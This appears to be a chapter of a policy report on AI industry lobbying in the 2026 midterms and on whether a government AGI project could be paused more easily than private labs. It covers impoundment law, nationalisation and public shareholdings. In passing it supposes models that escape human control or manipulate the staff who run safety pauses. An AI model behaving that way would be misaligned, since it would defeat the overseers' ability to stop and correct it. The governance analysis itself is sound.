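*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that the industry's super PACs mainly want a single national framework for AI that would override state laws. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The margin overstates how united the opposition was, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise fell through. The vote was still a heavy defeat for the industry, and California, Colorado and New York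 all have substantial AI laws.

The industry did better with the president. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order under which the government would review the most powerful models before release, but he cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called him to argue that a 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit their models up to 30 days before release but lets them refuse.

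Buntz describes the two versions as nearly identical, so the callers may have changed little apart from the length of the review. But reviewing a model before release is among the mildest restraints proposed, and three people could delay and weaken it in a day. Their calls cost almost nothing, so lobbying disclosures are a poor measure of this kind of influence. This influence also depends on who the president is and whose calls he takes. A contractor on a state project might have the same access, though few contractors are as famous or rich as Musk.

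### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and has the support of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit reported each network's spending and results shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

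| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85 percent) | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |
| Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

These totals add up to at least $117 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the tracker Tech Influence Watch found $79 million in House and Senate races. The networks' totals are presumably higher because they also count state contests and other costs. Even the larger figure is less than the four big companies spend on capital investment every hour and a half.

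The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) examined election filings a few days before the vote and found that the networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. A group that backs likely winners may be buying access more than changing results, and access can help it block a bill later.

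Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Bores lost a Democratic primary in New York City even though Public First had spent more. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated an opponent without gaining an ally. The victory also hurt the industry's fundraising. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said that he would not give again.

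In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor and then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

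The owners of AI companies also give much larger sums to politics in their own names, for many reasons. Musk, whose businesses include an AI company, put more than $445 million into the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it went to support Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Counting all this as AI lobbying would exaggerate the industry's efforts, since Musk also makes cars and rockets, but his donations are still one reason a president might take his calls.

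### Public opinion

Voters disliked AI more strongly than candidates feared the AI industry's spending. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Arab48 reported that Data for Progress, a polling organisation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters and found that about three-quarters would be less inclined to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, Stan reported.

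Spreading dollars across districts may protect AI less well than it protected bombers. Northrop could present B-2 contracts as good news almost anywhere in the country. Data centres are harder to promote, because they employ relatively few people once built and their neighbours worry about electricity bills. Texas and Ohio have some of the largest concentrations of new data centres, and Miller and colleagues describe how Democrats used local unease about them to defeat Republican incumbents in both states. A state project's data centres would have the same problem, unless the project could put them on remote federal land.

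The country swung towards the Democrats for many reasons besides AI, and some of those Republicans would have lost anyway. Voters who dislike data centres also don't necessarily want to halt frontier training. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her power bill might be content if the company built it in another state.

### Would the companies oppose a halt together?

Public First, which supports AI regulation, outspent Leading the Future in the midterms, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Amodei gave the Public First network $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. A state project that absorbed the laboratories might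 have no part that funded efforts to restrain another.

However, Public First campaigns for stricter rules, not a halt. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money". Anthropic needs chips, loans and customers as much as its rivals do. The split within the industry would probably help a politician who wanted compulsory safety tests or a longer review before release. The companies might unite against a bill to stop frontier training for several years, although some of Public First's donors are safety advocates who may care more about the danger than about profits. Short pauses could divide the companies differently, since some stopped training for a time in 2026 without being ordered to.

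The Senate's rules favour whoever wants to prevent a law. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A law to halt private AI development would need those 60 votes, a majority in the House, and either a president willing to sign it or enough votes to override a veto. The industry could block it with 41 senators. It can find them without being popular, and without winning close races if enough senators in safe seats take its side.

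The same 41 senators could in theory also hold up Meridian's annual funding, but the money would probably sit inside a large defence package that few senators would want to block. The new Congress will show how far voters' hostility can offset the industry's advantage. Its members will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote their states' AI laws and won with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending.

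## The case that one state project could be paused by one order

As few as 41 senators could block a law to halt private AI development. If the government ran the country's only frontier project, the president might not need a law, because he could tell the project's director to stop. Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in much this way in 1969.

The argument depends partly on the chain of command. Researchers in a merged project would answer to a director, who would answer to the president, perhaps through a cabinet secretary. The government can give orders to private companies too, but a company can challenge the official's authority in court. A contractor on the government's own project has fewer grounds for a challenge, because the government is the customer. If the government cancels the work, the contractor can claim its costs but normally can't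 insist on finishing.

Officials could also check more easily that a merged project had stopped training, because the government would own or lease the project's data centres and would already have people inside them. To confirm that several private companies had stopped, officials would need access to many commercial sites, where the chips used for training also run existing models for customers.

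The lack of domestic competitors probably matters most. A company that stops training may lose investors and its best researchers to a rival, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to stop first. A merged project could stop for three months without any other American laboratory gaining from it. A state programme that ran alongside private companies would lack this advantage, because those companies would still be training.

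### Five companies and one director

Having several decision-makers can make a complete pause unlikely even if all of them are fairly cautious. In an example with invented numbers, five companies train frontier models and all see the same worrying test result. Each decides independently and has an 80 percent chance of pausing. The chance that all five pause is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The most likely outcome, at 41 percent, is that four pause and one carries on. For all five to pause 80 percent of the time, each would have to be about 96 percent likely to pause.

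A single project pauses whenever its head orders it to. If its head is as cautious as the companies' chief executives, it would pause in 80 percent of cases. Even a head who ordered a pause in only a third of cases would stop the project as often as all five companies would pause together.

How much one holdout matters depends on why people want a pause. If they fear that any single laboratory could build a model that escapes human control, much of the risk remains when four companies out of five pause. If they want to slow the field while safety research catches up, four pauses still help a good deal. The state project looks worse for that second purpose, because the chance that nobody pauses is 20 percent, compared with about 1 in 3,000 for five independent companies.

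Real companies' decisions would be correlated, because they would see much of the same evidence and talk to the same officials. Suppose half of all alarms are clear and half are ambiguous, and each company pauses for 98 percent of the clear ones and 62 percent of the ambiguous ones. Each company still pauses 80 percent of the time overall, but all five now pause together about half the time. If the evidence always led all five to the same decision, they would pause together 80 percent of the time, as often as a single company would.

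Competition makes it less likely that all five companies will pause, because each one that pauses makes it more profitable for the rest to continue. If the first company has an 80 percent chance of pausing, and the chance falls by ten percentage points for each company after it, the chance that all five pause is only about 7 percent.

If a law lets the government order all five companies to stop, a pause requires only one government decision in either case. A president who would stop a state project 80 percent of the time might be about as willing to stop the companies. The remaining difference comes from compliance and coverage. If each organisation, public or private, fully obeys such an order 97 percent of the time, the state project stops in 78 percent of cases and all five companies stop in 69 percent.

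| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance that all five companies, or the one project, stop training |
|---|---|
| Five companies deciding independently | 33 percent |
| Five companies, with half the alarms clear and half ambiguous | 50 percent |
| Five companies, with each pause tempting the next to carry on | 7 percent |
| Five companies under one law | 69 percent |
| One state project | 78 percent |

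The law reduces the state project's advantage from 45 percentage points to 9. If the president were reluctant and gave the order only 30 percent of the time, the figures would be 29 percent for the project and 26 percent for the companies.

A law's other possible weakness is that it might miss a small company or one that trained its models in an unusual way. A state project has the same gap unless something prevents everyone else from training frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By taking over the computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without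 approval from Congress or the courts.

Creating a monopoly would therefore take legal power over private companies, and a government with that much power might be able to pause the companies without merging them. A fair comparison would be between a complete state monopoly and private companies subject to a similarly strong law. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson mention one alternative, in which several projects continue but each needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

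### MacAskill's "breathing space"

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related case for a monopoly in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do much of AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. A single developer would have "breathing space" to slow down then, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable". A single developer could also hold back particularly dangerous uses of AI and would find it easier to secure its models' weights.

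MacAskill wants the monopoly to be international. The United States would found it with eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and all the members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would make AGI arrive sooner, which he would gladly accept in exchange for developers having more control, including the ability to stop and start. Someone who thinks the world needs more time before AGI may reject that trade-off, because the project would speed up first and might never slow down.

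His proposal doesn't quite have a single chain of command either. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need wider agreement, but his examples of these don't include pausing, so the United States could presumably order or end a pause alone. But half the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. MacAskill includes the switches to prevent the United States from seizing the project after it creates AGI. They might also let an alarmed ally stop the work when the United States wanted to continue.

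He thinks an international project would constrain any one country more than an American one would, and might have a larger lead over competitors, although it would be more bureaucratic. He expects it to involve less racing than regulated private companies would, but a greater risk that someone abuses concentrated power. He calls his preference tentative and describes the Forethought note as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual publications. His argument gives some support to a monopoly in general, but rather less to a project that only the American president controls.

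### How a project could stop itself

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a "key advantage" of a centralised government AGI project is that it could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing. Companies publish such thresholds too, but they face competitive pressure to weaken them when a less careful rival gets ahead. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, and instead asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, drawing partly on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

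Under her design, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped at once, without waiting for the president to notice the problem. The staff member would need only one other person, a designated point of contact, to carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the staff member might have to justify the halt in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go within several more hours to a senior official and to an oversight board, which would decide whether to extend the pause or resume training.

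Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. She recognises the risk of sabotage and offers a more cautious version, in which staff can only request a pause and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. The choice between them depends on how fast a dangerous model could cause harm, which nobody knows.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis that the technical staff knew nothing about. But the data centres would be disconnected from outside networks for security, so nobody could shut them down remotely. Even in this design, which is meant to make stopping easy, the president would have to give the order to a designated person at the project and rely on someone there to carry it out.

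The most demanding part of the plan is a series of checkpoints. The technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, at four kinds of moment:

- before the main training run begins
- after it ends and before further training refines the model
- before the project's own staff start using the model
- before the model gets access to additional systems, data or computing power

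A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step and any decision to resume training after a pause. Unlike a company in today's industry, the project would stop by default if it didn't get that approval.

Having several decision-makers makes a project harder to stop when all of them must agree to stop, as with the five companies, but harder to continue when most of them must agree to continue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the board has five members, that four must agree, and that each independently votes yes 80 percent of the time. The board then approves a given step about 74 percent of the time, so a model passes all four checkpoints at the first attempt only about 30 percent of the time.

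Hastings-Woodhouse thinks very advanced models may become possible to build before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The board's members would come under heavy pressure to accept a weaker case, and she wants Congress to give the board its powers by law so that its decisions bind the project.

Her two main precedents fit poorly with the idea that the government could more easily restrain its own project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's nuclear weapons facilities. It can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which she considers the closest match for the binding powers she has in mind, licenses commercial power plants. Congress could therefore impose much the same checkpoints on private AI companies.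 An oversight board would have to assess several companies' models, but the government wouldn't need to merge the companies first.

### Whether anyone would give the order

The person who can pause a state project may be the one who least wants to. Stopping would embarrass a director who had promised Congress quick results, or a president who had announced the project. In May 2026, calls from technology leaders delayed Trump's order on model reviews. If he had been in charge of a merged project then, those calls could have affected every frontier model in the country.

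Hastings-Woodhouse's procedures address part of this objection, because junior staff could stop a run and a minority of the board could prevent the next one. But a halt by junior staff would need senior approval to last more than about an hour. She also models board appointments on those of the nuclear bodies, whose members the president chooses and the Senate confirms, so a president who wanted to race could look for members who agreed with him. A law that let the president pause private companies would have the same problem, though a worried company could still stop without his order.

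The order is also easy to reverse, because a project can store a half-trained model and resume training from the same point months later. The supermajority requirement would slow a restart, and a president who disliked the requirement might need Congress to change the law. This gives some protection for as long as Congress supports the board. The protection would be weaker if there were no such law and the president had ordered the pause on his own authority.

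Rivalry between teams inside one project should be less of an obstacle to a pause, because their shared director would gain nothing by letting one team continue. It seems more likely to affect what the director hears. A team that expected to lose its chips to another might play down a bad test result, leaving the director with no reason to order a pause.

Competition between companies may also reduce the need for pauses. Forethought notes that companies can publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and can build safer models if customers want them and can tell the difference. Telling the difference is hard, because customers can usually see whether a model has done a job well but not how it would behave with more freedom and less supervision. Still, if competition does make models safer, there would be fewer reasons to pause, and comparing only how reliably each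 arrangement can stop would leave out that benefit.

The most serious objection is that a project easy to pause would also be easy to misuse. Someone who can stop every frontier model in the country with one order can probably also decide what the models do. Hadshar and Davidson consider several protections, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. They doubt that these protections would be as robust as having several projects. A competing company has to offer people access to its models to survive, while a monopoly would do so only because a policy required it, and its leaders could change the policy.

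The project might also become powerful enough to ignore the order. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that a leading project's power would depend on how fast AI progressed, how long the rapid progress lasted and how little help the project needed from outsiders. They can't rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. A director with far better AI than the rest of the government might then be able to ignore the president. The leader of a private laboratory with the same advantage over the government might also ignore a regulator, but would be more likely to have rivals with comparable models.

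Hadshar and Davidson suggest a way to limit the danger without giving up the single point of control. The central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and private companies would adapt the models and sell access to them. The president could still halt the next large training run with one order, but the project would have much less control over how people used existing models. Its staff would still have access to each new model first.

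### Congress and the money

The president directs the government's own projects and Congress funds them, so each has some control. Congress could stop a state project against the president's wishes by refusing to fund it, and he would have no bill to veto. The president has less power to stop a project against the wishes of Congress, because Congress may have ordered him to spend the money.

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 in response to Richard Nixon's repeated refusals to spend money on programmes he disliked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains in *Impoundment Control Act* that a president can propose a deferral, or delay in spending, but not past the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Deferrals are allowed only to provide for contingencies, to make savings that greater efficiency or changed requirements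 allow, or where another law specifically permits them. Bobby Kogan, a former White House budget adviser, says in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* that "I hate this program" is not a legal reason for a deferral.

To cancel spending permanently, the president must propose a rescission to Congress. He can then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but he must release it if Congress hasn't approved the cancellation by then. Senators can't filibuster a rescission bill, so it needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate (Cato Institute, *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions*, 2026). In 2025 Congress approved about $9 billion of rescissions this way.

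This is an advantage for anyone trying to stop a state project, since an ordinary law to halt the private companies would need 60 votes in the Senate. Cancelling Meridian, the imaginary project with jobs in 330 House districts and 42 states, would still be difficult. Even if every other member supported the cancellation, the president would need 113 representatives and 34 senators from those places to vote against a programme that employed their constituents.

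A three-month pause would raise few of these problems, because the project could keep paying its staff, builders and electricity bills. The Act restricts withholding money, but does not require any particular training run to go ahead. GAO (1977) gave the example of a single appropriation for programmes A, B and C, and said that an agency that spent all of it on C would not be impounding anything. So if Congress had given the project money for AI research in general, a president could stop frontier training for longer by spending the money on safety tests instead.

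A president would have much less freedom to pause a project if Congress had specified what to build. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter wanted to finish part of the design of the Clinch River reactor, an experimental nuclear plant in Tennessee, and then abandon the project. The law authorised the reactor's design, construction and operation. GAO accepted that Carter could temporarily hold back the money, but concluded that the agency in charge had no legal authority to carry out his plan.

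It also worried that stopping early would settle the matter before Congress could debate it. The agency estimated that ending the project in July and restarting it in December would add between $346 million and $1.3 billion to a cost of about $2 billion, depending mainly on whether the project needed a new licence or a new site. Honouring existing contracts until December and then ending the project would cost only about $61 million. An AGI project could probably restart a training run much more cheaply, so Congress would have less reason to fear that a pause would settle the matter before it could debate.

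Carter wanted to stop the Clinch River project because he feared that such reactors would help nuclear weapons to spread, but this did not give him the power to stop it. GAO's *Use of Funds for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1978) concluded that the agency could use the reactor's funds to design, build and operate it but not to shut the project down. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) said that Congress and the administration had been in a stalemate since 1977.

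Presidents have more freedom to pause spending when another law gives them a reason for delay. On 20 January 2021, President Joe Biden paused construction of the Mexican border wall and spending on it. GAO's *Press Statement Appropriations Law Decision Regarding Border Wall* (2021) found that this did not violate the Impoundment Control Act, because the Department of Homeland Security had decided that existing projects should comply with environmental and other laws. The White House budget office had promised to spend the money "unless and until" Congress cancelled it, according to Roll Call's *Biden’s holdup of border wall funding didn’t violate law, GAO rules* (2021). The department then cancelled most of the previous administration's contracts and did not announce plans for a further 20 miles of barrier until June 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Border Barrier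 Funding Developments*. By contrast, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) found that officials broke the Act when they delayed money for a schools programme for policy reasons.

A president may be able to ignore these limits, because the Act is hard to enforce. A federal appeals court decided in August 2025 that only GAO can sue under it, not the people who lose the money, as reported in Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). Trump has also used "pocket rescissions", proposing a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over. He did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025. On 25 September 2026 he announced another, for $810 million of domestic spending, with the House out of session until November.

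GAO says pocket rescissions are illegal. The White House budget office replies that the Act forbids deferrals from running past the end of the fiscal year but sets no such limit on rescissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. The Supreme Court declined to block the 2025 cancellation, giving considerable weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, as Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reported. A president who stopped an AGI project on national security grounds might hope for similar treatment. But the method works only near the end of September and only on money about to expire, so it would not help much in an emergency in March. It may also become harder to use, because Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has sponsored a bill that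 would make the budget office release funds at least 90 days before they expire.

Congress could settle much of this in the law that founded the project. If the law required training to stop whenever the board rejected a safety case, the president could defend a long delay as compliance with the law, as Biden's officials did at the border. If Congress instead ordered the project to acquire AGI as quickly as possible, a president who wanted to stop could end up in Carter's position.

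## Would a state project replace the private lobby or add to it?

A state project would remove the private AI lobby only if it took over the companies and left their former owners with nothing to gain from further development. Whether they still had something to gain would depend partly on how the government paid them. If the companies instead became contractors to the project and went on selling their own models, anyone who wanted a halt would face the project's lobby as well as the companies'.

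### If the government merged the laboratories

Suppose the government bought the leading laboratories and merged them. Investors who received cash would lose nothing if the project later stopped, so they would have no financial reason to oppose a halt, but those who received shares in the project or royalties on its models would still want it to grow.

Paying the owners in cash would be very expensive. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that price, buying OpenAI alone would take 14 years of the budget of Meridian, the imaginary $100-billion-a-year project. If Congress didn't want to borrow that much, it might offer shares or future revenue instead, which would leave the old owners with a financial interest in the next training run.

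In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the owners of AI companies, whom he describes as oligarchs with a weapon of mass destruction, should get nothing if their companies are nationalised. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He was replying to some readers who took his October column on nationalisation as a call for a bailout, one of whom told him about the large sums France paid to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

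Confiscation would leave the former owners with no stake in the project and much less money to spend on politics. But they would fight it much harder than a purchase, and the law would probably favour them. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The Defense Production Act gives the government powers over contracts and supplies, but not the power to take over a company without paying for it.

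Even after a complete merger, chipmakers, builders and utilities would gain from every larger training run, because they would sell to the project instead of to the laboratories. Google and Meta would keep the rest of their businesses, which they are building around frontier models, so they would want the project to keep supplying better models.

Still, only a merger would let the president stop frontier training across the country with one order, because the other forms of state project leave companies outside the president's chain of command.

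### Why a full merger is unlikely

Nationalisation, the form that would be easiest to pause, is probably also the least likely. When TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalise the frontier laboratories, he said no (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Some people in the industry are less sure it won't happen. In June, Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026).

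Forcing the private AI companies to sell to the state would be hard in practice. Google, Meta and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is hard to separate from everything else they do. Their shareholders would lobby Congress and sue to stop the sale. Many officials also think competition between private companies produced the American lead in AI, and would worry that ending this competition would put the lead at risk.

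The government can probably get most of what it wants for national security without owning the companies. It could post officials inside the laboratories, require security clearances for researchers, take seats on company boards or require its advance approval for large training runs. Under soft nationalisation, it would normally add these measures one at a time, after each new scare, and keep outright ownership as a last resort.

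Soft nationalisation could include strong restraints, since the government could refuse to approve a large training run if each one needed its approval. But officials who had taken that power to protect a lead over China might not want to use it to slow American research. They would also face the same lobby as today, because the companies would still have their investors and customers.

### If the companies became contractors

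If the government hired the companies to work on AGI while they kept their commercial business, they would have two sources of income to defend. The project would also give them new supporters, such as agency staff and publicly funded researchers. The fear that a state project would add to the private lobby is therefore strongest for this arrangement, especially given how well defence contractors have protected their programmes.

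The Genesis Mission, the federal programme that applies AI to science, suggests who those supporters might be. Beaumont (2025), in *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, reports that Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order to combine the efforts of government, technology companies and universities. The Energy Department leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, lists the department's 17 national laboratories among the partners, along with Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia. The programme draws on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory is contributing two new computing systems.

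The first awards went to 278 projects with 342 participating institutions, including 142 universities and 157 companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities led 168 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. By October the number of projects had reached 297, and 12 teams had won larger second-stage awards worth $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Those teams' subjects include fusion, enzymes and geothermal energy.

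More than 15 other agencies have joined the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expects to raise its contribution from over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

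Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing power and access to their models. The four biggest spenders on data centres invest about that much every 30 hours. In return, hundreds of research teams may come to rely on the companies' products. Some of those teams might speak up for the companies in a dispute over regulation, and a university chemist would probably be a more sympathetic witness before Congress than a technology executive.

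The programme's director, Darío Gil, is already asking for more money. "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress," he said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He says the mission will take a decade and needs Congress to make it "their own". Its consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 in November.

So far these supporters haven't won him much. Both chambers, though controlled by the president's party, rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. In late November the department was still running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December. Gil also had to deny that his office was diverting other research money to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in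 *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Scientists who think a new programme is taking their grants may come to oppose it.

Most Genesis researchers might not mind a halt to frontier training, because they could keep using existing models. They would have more reason to oppose a limit on computing power. Contractors on an AGI project would depend much more directly on the next training run. The president could cancel Genesis without stopping any company's training, so the single-order argument doesn't work for a programme that leaves the companies in business.

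### When the government owns shares

Under soft nationalisation, the companies keep their owners and lobbyists, and the government may become an owner too. The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the company, without a board seat. Trump has since claimed a gain of about $60 billion.

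Officials have discussed similar deals with AI companies. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reported that on 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed he was talking to the companies' leaders about acquiring "pieces" of their firms. Sam Altman had been pushing the idea for about a year. That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger version, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Buntz describes as a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. People in the industry who liked the idea of a public fund had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

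In July, reports emerged that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading companies to contribute similar stakes to a public fund. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When TIME asked Trump in late September about taking shares in the labs, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." In November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, as quoted in Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

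Shares would give the Treasury a direct reason to avoid a halt. The table assumes OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion and a long halt would halve its value. The last column adds the government's share of after-tax profit to the 21 percent it takes in federal corporate tax.

| Government's holding | Value of the holding | Loss from a long halt | Government's part of each extra dollar of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
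| None | $0 | $0 | 21 cents |
| 5 percent | $70 billion | $35 billion | 25 cents |
| 50 percent | $700 billion | $350 billion | 60 cents |

A 5 percent stake would add only about four cents to what the government already collects from each dollar of profit, so by that measure it wouldn't change the government's interest very much. But the AI laboratories have had little profit to tax. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic, which expected its first profitable quarter, was the only partial exception. A shareholding is worth something even when the company is losing money. Its value could fall on the day a president proposed a halt, and a president who had boasted about earlier gains would have to explain the drop.

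If the government owned half of each company, it might lose more from a halt than any other investor. It might also feel obliged to rescue a laboratory that ran out of money, since its failure would wipe out a public asset. Fortune called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", though it noted that Sanders would at least collect the shares through a tax.

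Trump already uses the industry's earnings as an argument against regulating it. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) quotes him telling TIME that he had no need to destroy the industry and that "we're making a lot of money with that industry". He may have meant the country's income more than the Treasury's, but the government already earns money from AI hardware. Besides the Intel shares, it takes an estimated 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's sales of certain AI chips to China, according to Mint. An agreement with China to limit those chips would cost the Treasury that income.

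The companies might welcome a small public stake for the same reason. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests that giving up a few percent could be cheaper for them than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash fears that a government would be less willing to investigate a company it partly owned. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about the existing stakes, comparing the government to a referee with a personal interest in the teams.

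As a remedy, Kalash proposes putting the shares in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no voting rights and no special power over what the models do. This would make political meddling harder. It would do less to protect the option of a halt, because the president would still know what a halt would cost the fund, and the shares would give him no new power to order one.

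Voting shares could give him that power. The government already holds a special share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, and a similar share in an AI company could let it veto the start of a large training run. If Sanders's fund could vote its half of each company's shares, it could block almost anything the management proposed. Officials might not use such a power against their own financial interest, although governments do restrict industries that bring in a lot of revenue, such as tobacco.

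The existing stakes may not survive in their present form. Congress didn't approve them, and DeHaven expects the Democrats, who take control in January 2027, to investigate them.

### Keeping AGI in private companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI. People, funds and governments all over the world, including America's rivals, could buy shares in them. He argues that this would be more inclusive than an American state project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population.

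Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares in AGI companies so that they would defend the companies against seizure. He thinks the companies would need this support because they couldn't rely on local jobs for protection, as defence contractors do. They would employ few people for their size and might be blamed for job losses elsewhere. In effect, he would deliberately create the kind of constituency that advocates of a halt worry about.

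Bostrom doesn't intend these shareholders to prevent safety regulation. The US government would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively, but it could still block a dangerous product, or even shut down work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. But a long halt could cost shareholders as much as a seizure would, so they would have similar reasons to resist both. Under his plan, the shareholders would include foreign governments and many more ordinary savers than today.

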